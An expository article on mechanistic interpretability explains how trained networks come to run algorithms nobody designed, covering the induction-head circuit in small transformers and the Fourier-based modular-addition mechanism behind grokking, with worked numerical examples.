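# Algorithms inside trained neural networks that nobody designed or predicted

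## What a training setup specifies and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write a training program that sets the weights, starting from random values and changing them a little at a time until the network does well on a set of examples. The trained network turns inputs into outputs through a sequence of internal computations. That sequence, described at a level a person can follow, is the network's learned algorithm, or mechanism, and the training program does not contain it. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. This field tries to recover learned mechanisms by examining trained networks. Researchers have recovered mechanisms for a number of small networks and for some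 behaviours of large language models, mostly after training had ended.

### The four ingredients

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into four components, all of them explicit and measurable:

- the architecture, which fixes the form of the function (which simple operations, in which order) and leaves the weights blank;
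- the data, a collection of examples;
- the task, a formula called the loss or objective, which scores how badly the network does on the data;
- the learning rule, an equation for updating the weights, together with a recipe for drawing the initial ones and settings such as the size of each update (hyperparameters).

These choices make up the training setup, which can take very little code. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a complete program for training and running a small language model, written in 200 lines of Python without outside libraries. The code doesn't describe how the trained network will predict text.

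The learning rule is nearly always some version of gradient descent. At each step the program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly while the others stayed put. It then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss L, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a single weight w might start at 0, with the loss (w − 3)². The gradient is 2(w − 3), or −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The gradient is then −4.8, so the next step moves the weight to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network means doing this for billions of weights at once, usually on a small batch of examples per step. The gradient for each weight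 depends on the current values of the others. The equation includes the loss but has no term for how the network should arrive at its answers.

In one sense, a training setup leaves nothing open. Once the random starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed, the program determines the final weights, apart from rounding errors in the hardware. Stein and Raidl (2026), two philosophers of science, point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that a researcher with the code, the data and the settings already has a fully accurate description of how the weights will move. Simon and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty of understanding training to complexity rather than to anything hidden. The setup does leave open how much a person can work out from it without running the program, and running it yields only a very long list of numbers.

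### The transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a form that suits the study of mechanisms. The program first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which is enough for different layers to keep different information in different directions.

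Attention heads move information between positions. At position i a head computes a set of positive numbers A_ij, one for each position j up to and including i, which sum to 1. It then adds this vector to the stream:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices of learned weights. The numbers A_ij come from two more matrices, which turn the stream at i into a "query" and the stream at j into a "key"; the better query and key match, the larger A_ij. Elhage and colleagues draw a useful consequence from this. Where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, so a researcher can study the two apart.

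The other main component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. All components read from and write to the same stream, so a later head can use what an earlier head wrote. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, depend on this.

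After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, which lets researchers look for when a mechanism appeared.

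Sometimes the architecture alone largely determines what a network can learn. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and a final matrix. No information can pass between positions, so at best the network can reproduce how often one token follows another in the data. We can derive this before training. Adding layers rapidly increases the range of possible mechanisms.

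### What it means to run an algorithm

Suppose a network trains on 13 of the 16 sums of two numbers from 0 to 3, and the three cells with question marks stay out of the training data:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | ? | ? |

A lookup table that stores the 13 answers and returns the most common one (3) for any other input fits the training examples perfectly. So do ordinary addition and addition on a five-hour clock, where the count goes back to 0 after 4. For 3 + 3, these three functions give 3, 6 and 1 respectively. All three fit the examples equally well, so if training reliably produces one of them, the reason must lie in the rest of the setup, such as which functions the architecture expresses easily or which ones gradient descent reaches first. Simon and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem,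 under which no single learning strategy can generalize on completely arbitrary data. Deep learning must therefore exploit features that real datasets share. They write that it is still unclear how training picks a good function out of the enormous number that a network could express.

Checking the three missing sums would distinguish these candidates. But two algorithms can also give the same answer for every input and differ only in their steps, as when one child adds by counting on fingers and another by recalling the answer. Because a claim that a network runs a particular algorithm is about those steps, it needs evidence from inside the network.

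Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out what that evidence has to look like, using a task from psychology. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. To show that a network implements it, a researcher has to find the part of the network's activity that represents each intermediate result, and then change it. For example, if the input is two squares and two stars, the answer is "yes". The researcher runs the network separately on two squares, a star and a moon, records the activity that supposedly holds the result for the second pair, and pastes it into the original run. The algorithm, given "same" and "different", now implies "no".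 The network's output should also change to "no", and its output after every other swap of this kind should match what the algorithm implies.

Geiger and colleagues first show this in a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. Two of its neurons compare the first pair of inputs. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero, so their outputs are equal exactly when the inputs are. Researchers found no group of neurons that made this comparison in networks that had learned the task by gradient descent. They found the structure only after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, that is, looked at weighted combinations of neurons.

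Interpretability researchers call the heads, neurons and weights that carry out a mechanism its circuit. They also use ablation, a blunter test than swapping, in which they remove or overwrite some of the internal activity to see what depends on it. Ablation can give misleading results. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function.

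Whether a network appears to run a given algorithm depends partly on how freely the researcher can match the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions some matching will fit any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 100% on swap tests for an algorithm that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Restricting the matching to linear functions blocks this trivial result, but ambiguity can survive even under strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive-or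 (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Two incompatible algorithms both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Richer tasks may narrow down the algorithm better than this toy case, but the result is a reason for care in assuming that only one algorithm fits a network.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can easily implement an algorithm in this minimal sense. They argue that an algorithm becomes a good explanation when it predicts what the network will do on untried inputs, which gives some reason to prefer simple matchings. For example, someone who has established that a network does clock addition can predict its answer to 3 + 3.

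### Undesigned, unpredicted, unpredictable

People often treat three claims about these mechanisms as one: that nobody designed them, that nobody predicted them, and that nobody could have predicted them.

"Nobody designed it" is a claim about where the weights came from. It holds for practically every trained network, with some qualification. The inventors of the attention head intended it to carry information between positions, so any mechanism that does this is partly due to their design. The network of Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, was fully designed, with its weights set by hand.

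The claim that nobody predicted an algorithm is a historical one, and a single document containing the prediction, dated before the discovery, would refute it. Elhage and colleagues observe that the makers of large models routinely discover capabilities they had not known about, even years after training. But predicting a capability is different from predicting the mechanism behind it. A developer might foresee that a model will add numbers without knowing what algorithm it will use.

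"Nobody could have predicted it" is a much stronger claim than "nobody predicted it". The lack of a prediction does little to show that prediction was impossible, because perhaps nobody tried. Whether prediction was possible also depends on what the predictor has to work with. Anyone who can do a trial run of the same training program can examine the result and use it to forecast the next run.

Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, used tomato plants as a comparison in Quanta Magazine. A tomato seed put in the ground grows into a tomato plant, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The gardener didn't design the plant and can't explain how it works, but can confidently predict what will grow because they have seen tomato plants before.

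It matters what kind of prediction someone has made. A retrodiction derives an already known mechanism from the training setup. If the derivation is sound, the setup contained enough information to reach the mechanism, which counts against the claim that nobody could have predicted it. But the known answer may have guided the choice of simplifying assumptions. A conditional forecast says whether or when a known mechanism will appear in a new training run. This is a real test because the forecast can fail, but it relies on somebody having seen the mechanism before. An advance prediction uses the training setup to identify a mechanism before anyone has found it in a network. Only this kind contradicts the claim that nobody predicted the mechanism. Forecasts of performance are not predictions of mechanisms. Researchers can often extrapolate the loss of a large network from the losses of smaller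 ones, but many different mechanisms could produce the same loss.

### Prediction opacity and learning opacity

In philosophy, Stein and Raidl draw a related distinction between "prediction opacity" and "learning opacity". Prediction opacity means not knowing why a trained network makes its predictions or, as they also put it, which real-world patterns its function encodes. Learning opacity means not understanding how the weights change during training or the phenomena that arise along the way, such as how fast training converges and what sort of solution it settles on.

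The complaint about learning predates the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote that deep learning lacks "algorithmic transparency" because nobody understands how its powerful optimization procedures work or can guarantee beforehand that they will work on a new problem. Stein and Raidl also credit Boge, who in 2022 described the way a network changes its function in response to data as opaque, and Søgaard, who in 2023 defined "training-opacity" as experts' inability to tell, on inspection, how the training data led to the parameters. Stein and Raidl's own notion is broader than Søgaard's because it covers every puzzling feature of the training process, not only the influence of the data.

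Stein and Raidl argue that full access does not remove learning opacity, because even experts usually cannot anticipate what a choice in the setup will do. They cite experiments in which changing only the spread of the random initial weights moved the test error by about 12 percentage points or determined whether training converged. In another experiment, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. These results concern speed, error rates and individual outputs. They do not show whether the mechanism also changed, since two networks with quite different weights may still run the same algorithm.

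Stein and Raidl expect that progress on learning opacity would most likely help with prediction opacity, since the learning process directly produces the trained function. It is less certain that progress on prediction opacity would help with learning opacity. A researcher can decode a trained network step by step and know exactly why it gives each answer, without being able to say why training arrived at that mechanism rather than another that fits the same examples.

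## Reading the weights of small language models: induction heads

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that they had worked out the algorithm of induction heads from the weights of a small language model. Induction heads continue repeated patterns (after A B … A, they predict B). Chris Olah, one of the group, had discovered them.

Elhage and colleagues simplified the problem by leaving out the MLP layers. Their models had one or two attention layers, usually with 12 heads each, and were trained on ordinary text. In these models, nearly everything except the softmax inside each head is matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply the matrices together to see how each input token affects each output.

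### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues studied separately where each head looks and what it copies. In the first layer the residual stream holds only the embedding of each position's own token (these models supply information about position separately). Position aside, the score that decides how much position i attends to position j therefore depends on just two tokens:

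score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Here W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and softmax turns the scores into the attention weights A_ij. Elhage and colleagues multiplied in the embedding matrix on both sides. This gave a table, which they call the head's QK circuit, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, listing how strongly any token attends to any other. A second table, the OV circuit, lists how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the logit of each next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so they looked at the largest entries and at summary statistics.

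Read this way, a one-layer model is a huge collection of three-token rules of the form "if the current token is B and A occurred earlier, make C more likely". One such rule completes "keep … in" with "mind", and another completes "keep … at" with "bay". Elhage and colleagues also used the tables to find many mistakes, which occur because one table determines where a head looks and another determines what it predicts. A single head that makes both phrases more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

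Most heads in the one-layer model copied, meaning that attending to a token made that token more likely to come next. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) gives the example prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can complete it because it learned in training to attend from "Doctor" to common surnames, and to make "Smith" more likely when it attends to "Smith". It fails if the doctor has an invented name like Gigamuru, because it has no such associations for that name.

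To predict "Gigamuru" correctly, the head at the second "Doctor" would have to pick out the name because "Doctor" came just before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a single head cannot do this, because its score depends on the two tokens being compared and not on the token before either.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem that also covers many heads working together. Their proof uses a game. Alice holds k bits, f₁ to f_k. Bob holds a number i and has to find out the bit f_i from a single message sent by Alice. Alice doesn't know i, so the message must contain at least k bits of information. Now suppose that a one-layer transformer always completes patterns correctly, and give it this sequence:

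e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Bob sets e_i to "?" and every other e to 0. The last token is "?", and the only earlier "?" stands right before f_i, so the correct completion is f_i. Each head's output at the end is a weighted average over positions, and what a position contributes depends only on its own token and place and on the final "?". Alice can therefore add up the contributions of all the f's without knowing i and send Bob the total. Bob adds the contributions of the other tokens and computes the answer. With h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision, the message takes roughly h × m × p bits, so that product has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. The argument fails for two layers because the vector at f_i can contain information about e_i after the first layer. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the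 length.

The theorem doesn't rule out a brute-force one-layer solution in models of the size that people were studying. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer and 768 dimensions, and processed texts of up to 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, well above the minimum. But training did not find such a solution. Olsson and colleagues checked one-layer models throughout training and never saw an induction head. Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues had earlier had trouble training one-layer transformers on this task but succeeded with two layers.

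### The two-layer circuit

In the two-layer model, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies its token into the residual stream. Each position then holds a record of its own token and, in a different set of directions, of the token before it. The induction head in the second layer compares the current token with the previous-token record at each earlier position. Where the two match, it attends to that position and copies its token, which is the one that followed the current token the last time it appeared.

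For example, take the sequence A B C A and a vocabulary of only these three tokens, written as the one-hot vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). Let the residual stream have six numbers at each position, three for the token itself and three, initially zero, for its predecessor. After the first layer it contains:

| Position | Token | Token's own record | Predecessor record |
|---|---|---|---|
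| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The model must now predict what follows position 4. Suppose the induction head's query is the current token's vector multiplied by 5, or (5, 0, 0), and its keys are the predecessor records. The dot products of the query with the four keys are 0, 5, 0 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, position 2 receives 148.4 / 151.4, or 98% of the attention, and the other three positions receive about 0.7% each.

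The head then copies the tokens' own records in these proportions, which gives (0.013, 0.980, 0.007). If these are the logits, the model predicts B, which has by far the highest score. B's probability also depends on how much the head's output weights scale the logits. Without scaling, softmax gives B a probability of only 57%, but if the weights multiply the logits by 5, the probability rises to 98%.

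Without the first-layer head, the induction head could compare its query only with each token's own record. The query would match positions 1 and 4, which both hold A, and the induction head would copy A.

This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so the circuit can repeat a name the model has never seen. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the head in the trained model attends to a special token at the start and has almost no effect.

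### Checking the circuit against the weights

Elhage and colleagues noticed the induction heads from their attention patterns on the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token about to come next. Because a single familiar passage is poor evidence, they also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right positions.

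Elhage and colleagues then examined the weights. If the account is correct, the matrix that matches the current token against predecessor records should give high scores when the tokens are the same, and the OV circuit should make each attended token raise its own logit. They tested this with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. Here a positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens boosts itself. Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in all the induction heads the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. They considered whether the test was circular, since they had chosen these heads partly for their strong connection to the first layer, but a strong connection could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

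They later found a bug in the code that measured connections between heads. The original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. The corrected one shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests the simple account more strictly in another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer and two induction heads. Causal scrubbing takes the parts of the computation that are irrelevant under a hypothesis and runs them on a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict just as well as before. On tokens where induction tends to help, feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The textbook account, in which keys come only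 from the previous-token head and queries and values only from the token embeddings, recovered just 35% of that difference, and its description of the queries was the weakest part. A broader account, in which queries and keys could use the last three tokens and several other first-layer heads also contributed, recovered 86%. The textbook circuit is therefore real, but it simplifies the mechanism in this model.

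A different circuit can also produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a method that uses positions. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and records its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. In A B C A, the earlier head would write "position 1" at the last A, and the induction head would attend to position 2. This requires the residual stream to contain information about position. GPT-2 puts it there but the Anthropic models do not, so anyone who knew the Anthropic models' architecture could have ruled out this method for them before training.

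The architecture usually leaves several options open, and the final weights don't show why training settled on one of them. Elhage and colleagues guess that in a small model a couple of induction heads reduce the loss more than the extra three-token rules those heads could have stored instead. Testing that guess would take evidence beyond the final weights, such as checkpoints from training or networks trained on different data.

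### Scoring heads by what they do

Reading weights becomes much harder once a model has MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues, who wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head has to pass two tests:

- Prefix matching: the researchers repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times. The score is the average share of attention that the head gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.
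- Copying: they compute the head's direct contribution to the logits and compare how much it raises the attended token with how much it raises the other tokens in the sample. The score runs from −1 to 1.

In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with the eigenvalue measures. Tom Lieberum used the same behavioural criterion to find candidate induction heads in the publicly available models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

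Many later studies use only the first score, prefix matching. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) justifies this by arguing that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so copying hardly distinguishes induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) also relies on prefix matching, which it computes separately for speech and text tokens and describes as a proxy for the mechanism.

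The second test is worth keeping. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attended to the right token and then made it less likely, and prefix matching alone would count these as induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced mechanisms back to the training examples that promote them, and found that a probe based only on prefix matching did this worse than one that also covered the head's output.

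Neither score has a natural cut-off. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) shows a model 50 random tokens twice and ranks its heads by prefix matching. It sets the cut-off where the sorted scores level off, but a head must score above 0.1 to count, and any head above 0.3 counts automatically. The number of induction heads reported for a model depends on choices like these.

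### Removing heads

To find out how much induction heads matter, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on in-context learning, defined here as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They first ran each model and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the others forced to attend to the same places as before. This isolates what the removed head copies, but it hides some of the value of previous-token heads, which help mainly by influencing where induction heads attend.

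They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations on models with one to six layers. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads improved the score. They attributed this to damage to the model's ordinary predictions, which leaves more tokens for which copying from the context helps. In small models with MLP layers, the effect was also clear but harder to interpret, because removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer that depends on it. Removing one induction head in a six-layer model had the opposite effect from removing the others, and the researchers could not explain why.

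Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models, where they would have taken much more compute. Their main evidence for these models was that induction heads appeared early in training, over the same stretch in which in-context learning improved. Something else might have caused both, such as the model learning then to combine heads across layers in many ways at once. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones. "It's not purporting to explain the entire mechanism," Jacob Hilton of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine.

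Removing one head at a time can make a head look less important than it is, as in the cases of self-repair mentioned earlier. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only network to label images using examples in its input. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. When the researchers instead left only one second-layer head on at a time, the network reached 98% accuracy with the strongest head, and also did well with some of the others. The heads' effects added together, and several previous-token heads fed several induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that when certain induction heads in a 160-million-parameter language model became weaker, others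 became stronger.

### Looser matching in larger models

Some heads that pass the tests on random tokens also do more abstract things. Olsson and colleagues described three in their 13-billion-parameter model. One repeats text literally. Another helps with translation. Given a sentence in English and French and then part of it in German, it attends to the earlier words that correspond to the next German one. The third handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. On problems like this, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

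They suggested that these heads run the same match-and-copy procedure on representations of meaning that earlier layers build. If "June" and "March" have similar representations, a lookup for one will also find the other. They could not confirm this from the weights. *Universal Response* (2024) states that nobody had yet extended the two-layer circuit analysis to large models.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separated literal from looser copying in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including two from Meta's Llama series. Such models split a rare word like "waxwing" into several tokens (w, ax and wing). The researchers ran a model on a text that repeats itself, and on a second text in which random tokens replaced the first copy, so there was nothing to repeat. They moved one head's output from the first run into the second and measured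 which tokens became more likely. Some heads made the next token more likely. Others made the token after that more likely, which suggests that they had carried over the whole word. The two groups overlapped little, and heads in the second group tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually store its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then replaced the output of the top heads in each group with its average. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Without the word-copying heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but copied nonsense as well as before. It could still copy ordinary English words after either change. After losing 32 token-copying heads, the model paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines"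 in one case. Results for Pythia, the oldest of the four models, were less clear. These ablations provide a kind of causal evidence the 2022 work lacked for large models, but for copying and translation rather than for in-context learning as a whole.

Induction heads also differ in where they attend when a token has occurred several times. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads attended little to it, so they must have used more context than a single preceding token. The study covered only attention patterns in one layer of one model and doesn't show how much these differences affect the model's predictions. *Which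 Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

### What people expected beforehand

Engineers had built something very similar by hand several years earlier. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) adds a memory of recent words to a recurrent network, an older type of model that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. The memory uses earlier hidden states as keys for the stored words. To predict the next word, the program takes the dot product of the current hidden state with each key and favours the words whose keys match. It can predict a word outside the model's vocabulary once it has appeared in the text. *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling* (2017)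 uses a similar memory, in which the key for each word is the network's state when it generated that word.

In both designs the key describes what came before a word and the value is the word itself. An induction head has the same arrangement, but it arose from training, whereas people designed the cache's lookup. By 2017 researchers knew that a language model benefits from looking up what followed similar contexts, so a well-read researcher might have guessed that a trained transformer would do something like this.

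That does not amount to predicting the circuit. Both cache papers predate the transformer, so they could not have described how its heads would divide the computation. Some of the pieces were known by 2021. Several groups had reported heads that attend to the previous token, and attention in translation systems often fell on the word about to be translated. Olsson and colleagues later noted the resemblance to induction heads. None of this earlier work describes one head recording each token's predecessor so that another head can search those records. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives instructions for constructing induction heads by hand, but it builds on their discovery.

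Once they knew the mechanism, Olsson and colleagues could make a conditional forecast and test it. If one-layer models fail because a key contains nothing about the preceding token, then supplying that information should fix the problem. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position j with the key at position j − 1:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

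## Reading the weights of a network that learned modular addition

Modular addition is a small enough task to check in full, whereas claims about induction heads rest on samples because nobody can run a language model on every possible text. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, then worked out its method from the weights. The network places each number on several circles and adds by rotating around them.

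### The task and the network

Addition modulo 113 is clock addition with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

The input is three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer. It has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream, for a total of about 226,000 weights. Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training took 40,000 updates, each based on the whole training set. It also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so that unneeded weights end up close to zero.

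The network fitted its training sums early but got unseen sums right only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. By the end of training, its average loss on the unseen sums was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the correct answer.

A programmer would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. But the network's input doesn't represent how large a number is. Each number is a token with its own row of 128 weights, which start out random, so at first 5 is no closer to 6 than to 80.

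### Adding by rotation

At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113, where 2π is a full turn. With k = 1, the 113 numbers lie around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With k = 2, counting from 0 to 112 goes around the circle twice. Because 113 is prime, each number still has its own position at every frequency. There are 56 different frequencies, since k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same arrangement. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the sum wraps around at 113 automatically.

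With w_k standing for 2πk/113, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues describe is as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b. It does this at a handful of frequencies.
2. Call the coordinates of a (x_a, y_a) and those of b (x_b, y_b). The attention heads and the MLP layer combine them into the coordinates (X, Y) of the sum, following the angle-addition identities:
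   X = cos(w_k(a+b)) = x_a x_b − y_a y_b
   Y = sin(w_k(a+b)) = y_a x_b + x_a y_b
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score at each frequency, and add up its scores:
   X cos(w_k c) + Y sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a+b−c))

If c is the correct answer, then a + b − c is a multiple of 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1. For any other c, the cosine is below 1.

Much of this is easy for a transformer. The embedding is a lookup table, so the network only needs to store 113 values of each wave instead of computing cosines. In the scoring formula, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) do not depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights. The hard part is multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, because both vary with the input and a weight matrix can only scale its inputs and add them up.

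A clock with 7 hours is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 5 and b = 4, so that the correct answer is 2. With k = 1, the coordinates of 5 are (−0.223, −0.975) and those of 4 are (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give

cosine of the sum: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222

sine of the sum: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

Apart from rounding, this is the position of 2 on the circle. The scores of all seven candidates, with one frequency and then with two, are:

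| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.62. At k = 2 those neighbours lie further from 2 on the circle and score −0.22. Adding the scores from both frequencies widens the lead, with 2 for the correct answer and 0.40 for each neighbour. Including k = 3, the only other frequency on this clock, would give 3 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

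### Why 113 hours need several frequencies

On the larger clock, a single frequency separates the candidates very poorly. The circle now has 113 points, and a point next to the correct answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below the correct answer's score of 1. This is true for every frequency, because each one puts the same 113 points in a different order.

The correct answer would still have the highest logit. But softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so with a lead of 0.0015, the network would have to multiply its logits by about 4,500 to make the correct answer a thousand times as likely as the next most likely answer. That would take large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

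The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 8, which score 0.998 because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. The same answers score −0.990 at frequency 35. Answers off by 16 score 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.96 at frequency 35, but −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59. Multiplying the scores by 3 is then enough for the thousandfold ratio.

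### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues used the discrete Fourier transform, a standard way to measure how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 pairs of waves, each pair a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. Each of the embedding's 128 dimensions is such a list, with one entry per input number. The embedding contained only six frequencies to any notable degree, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them. An embedding that gave each number an arbitrary label would contain all frequencies in similar amounts.

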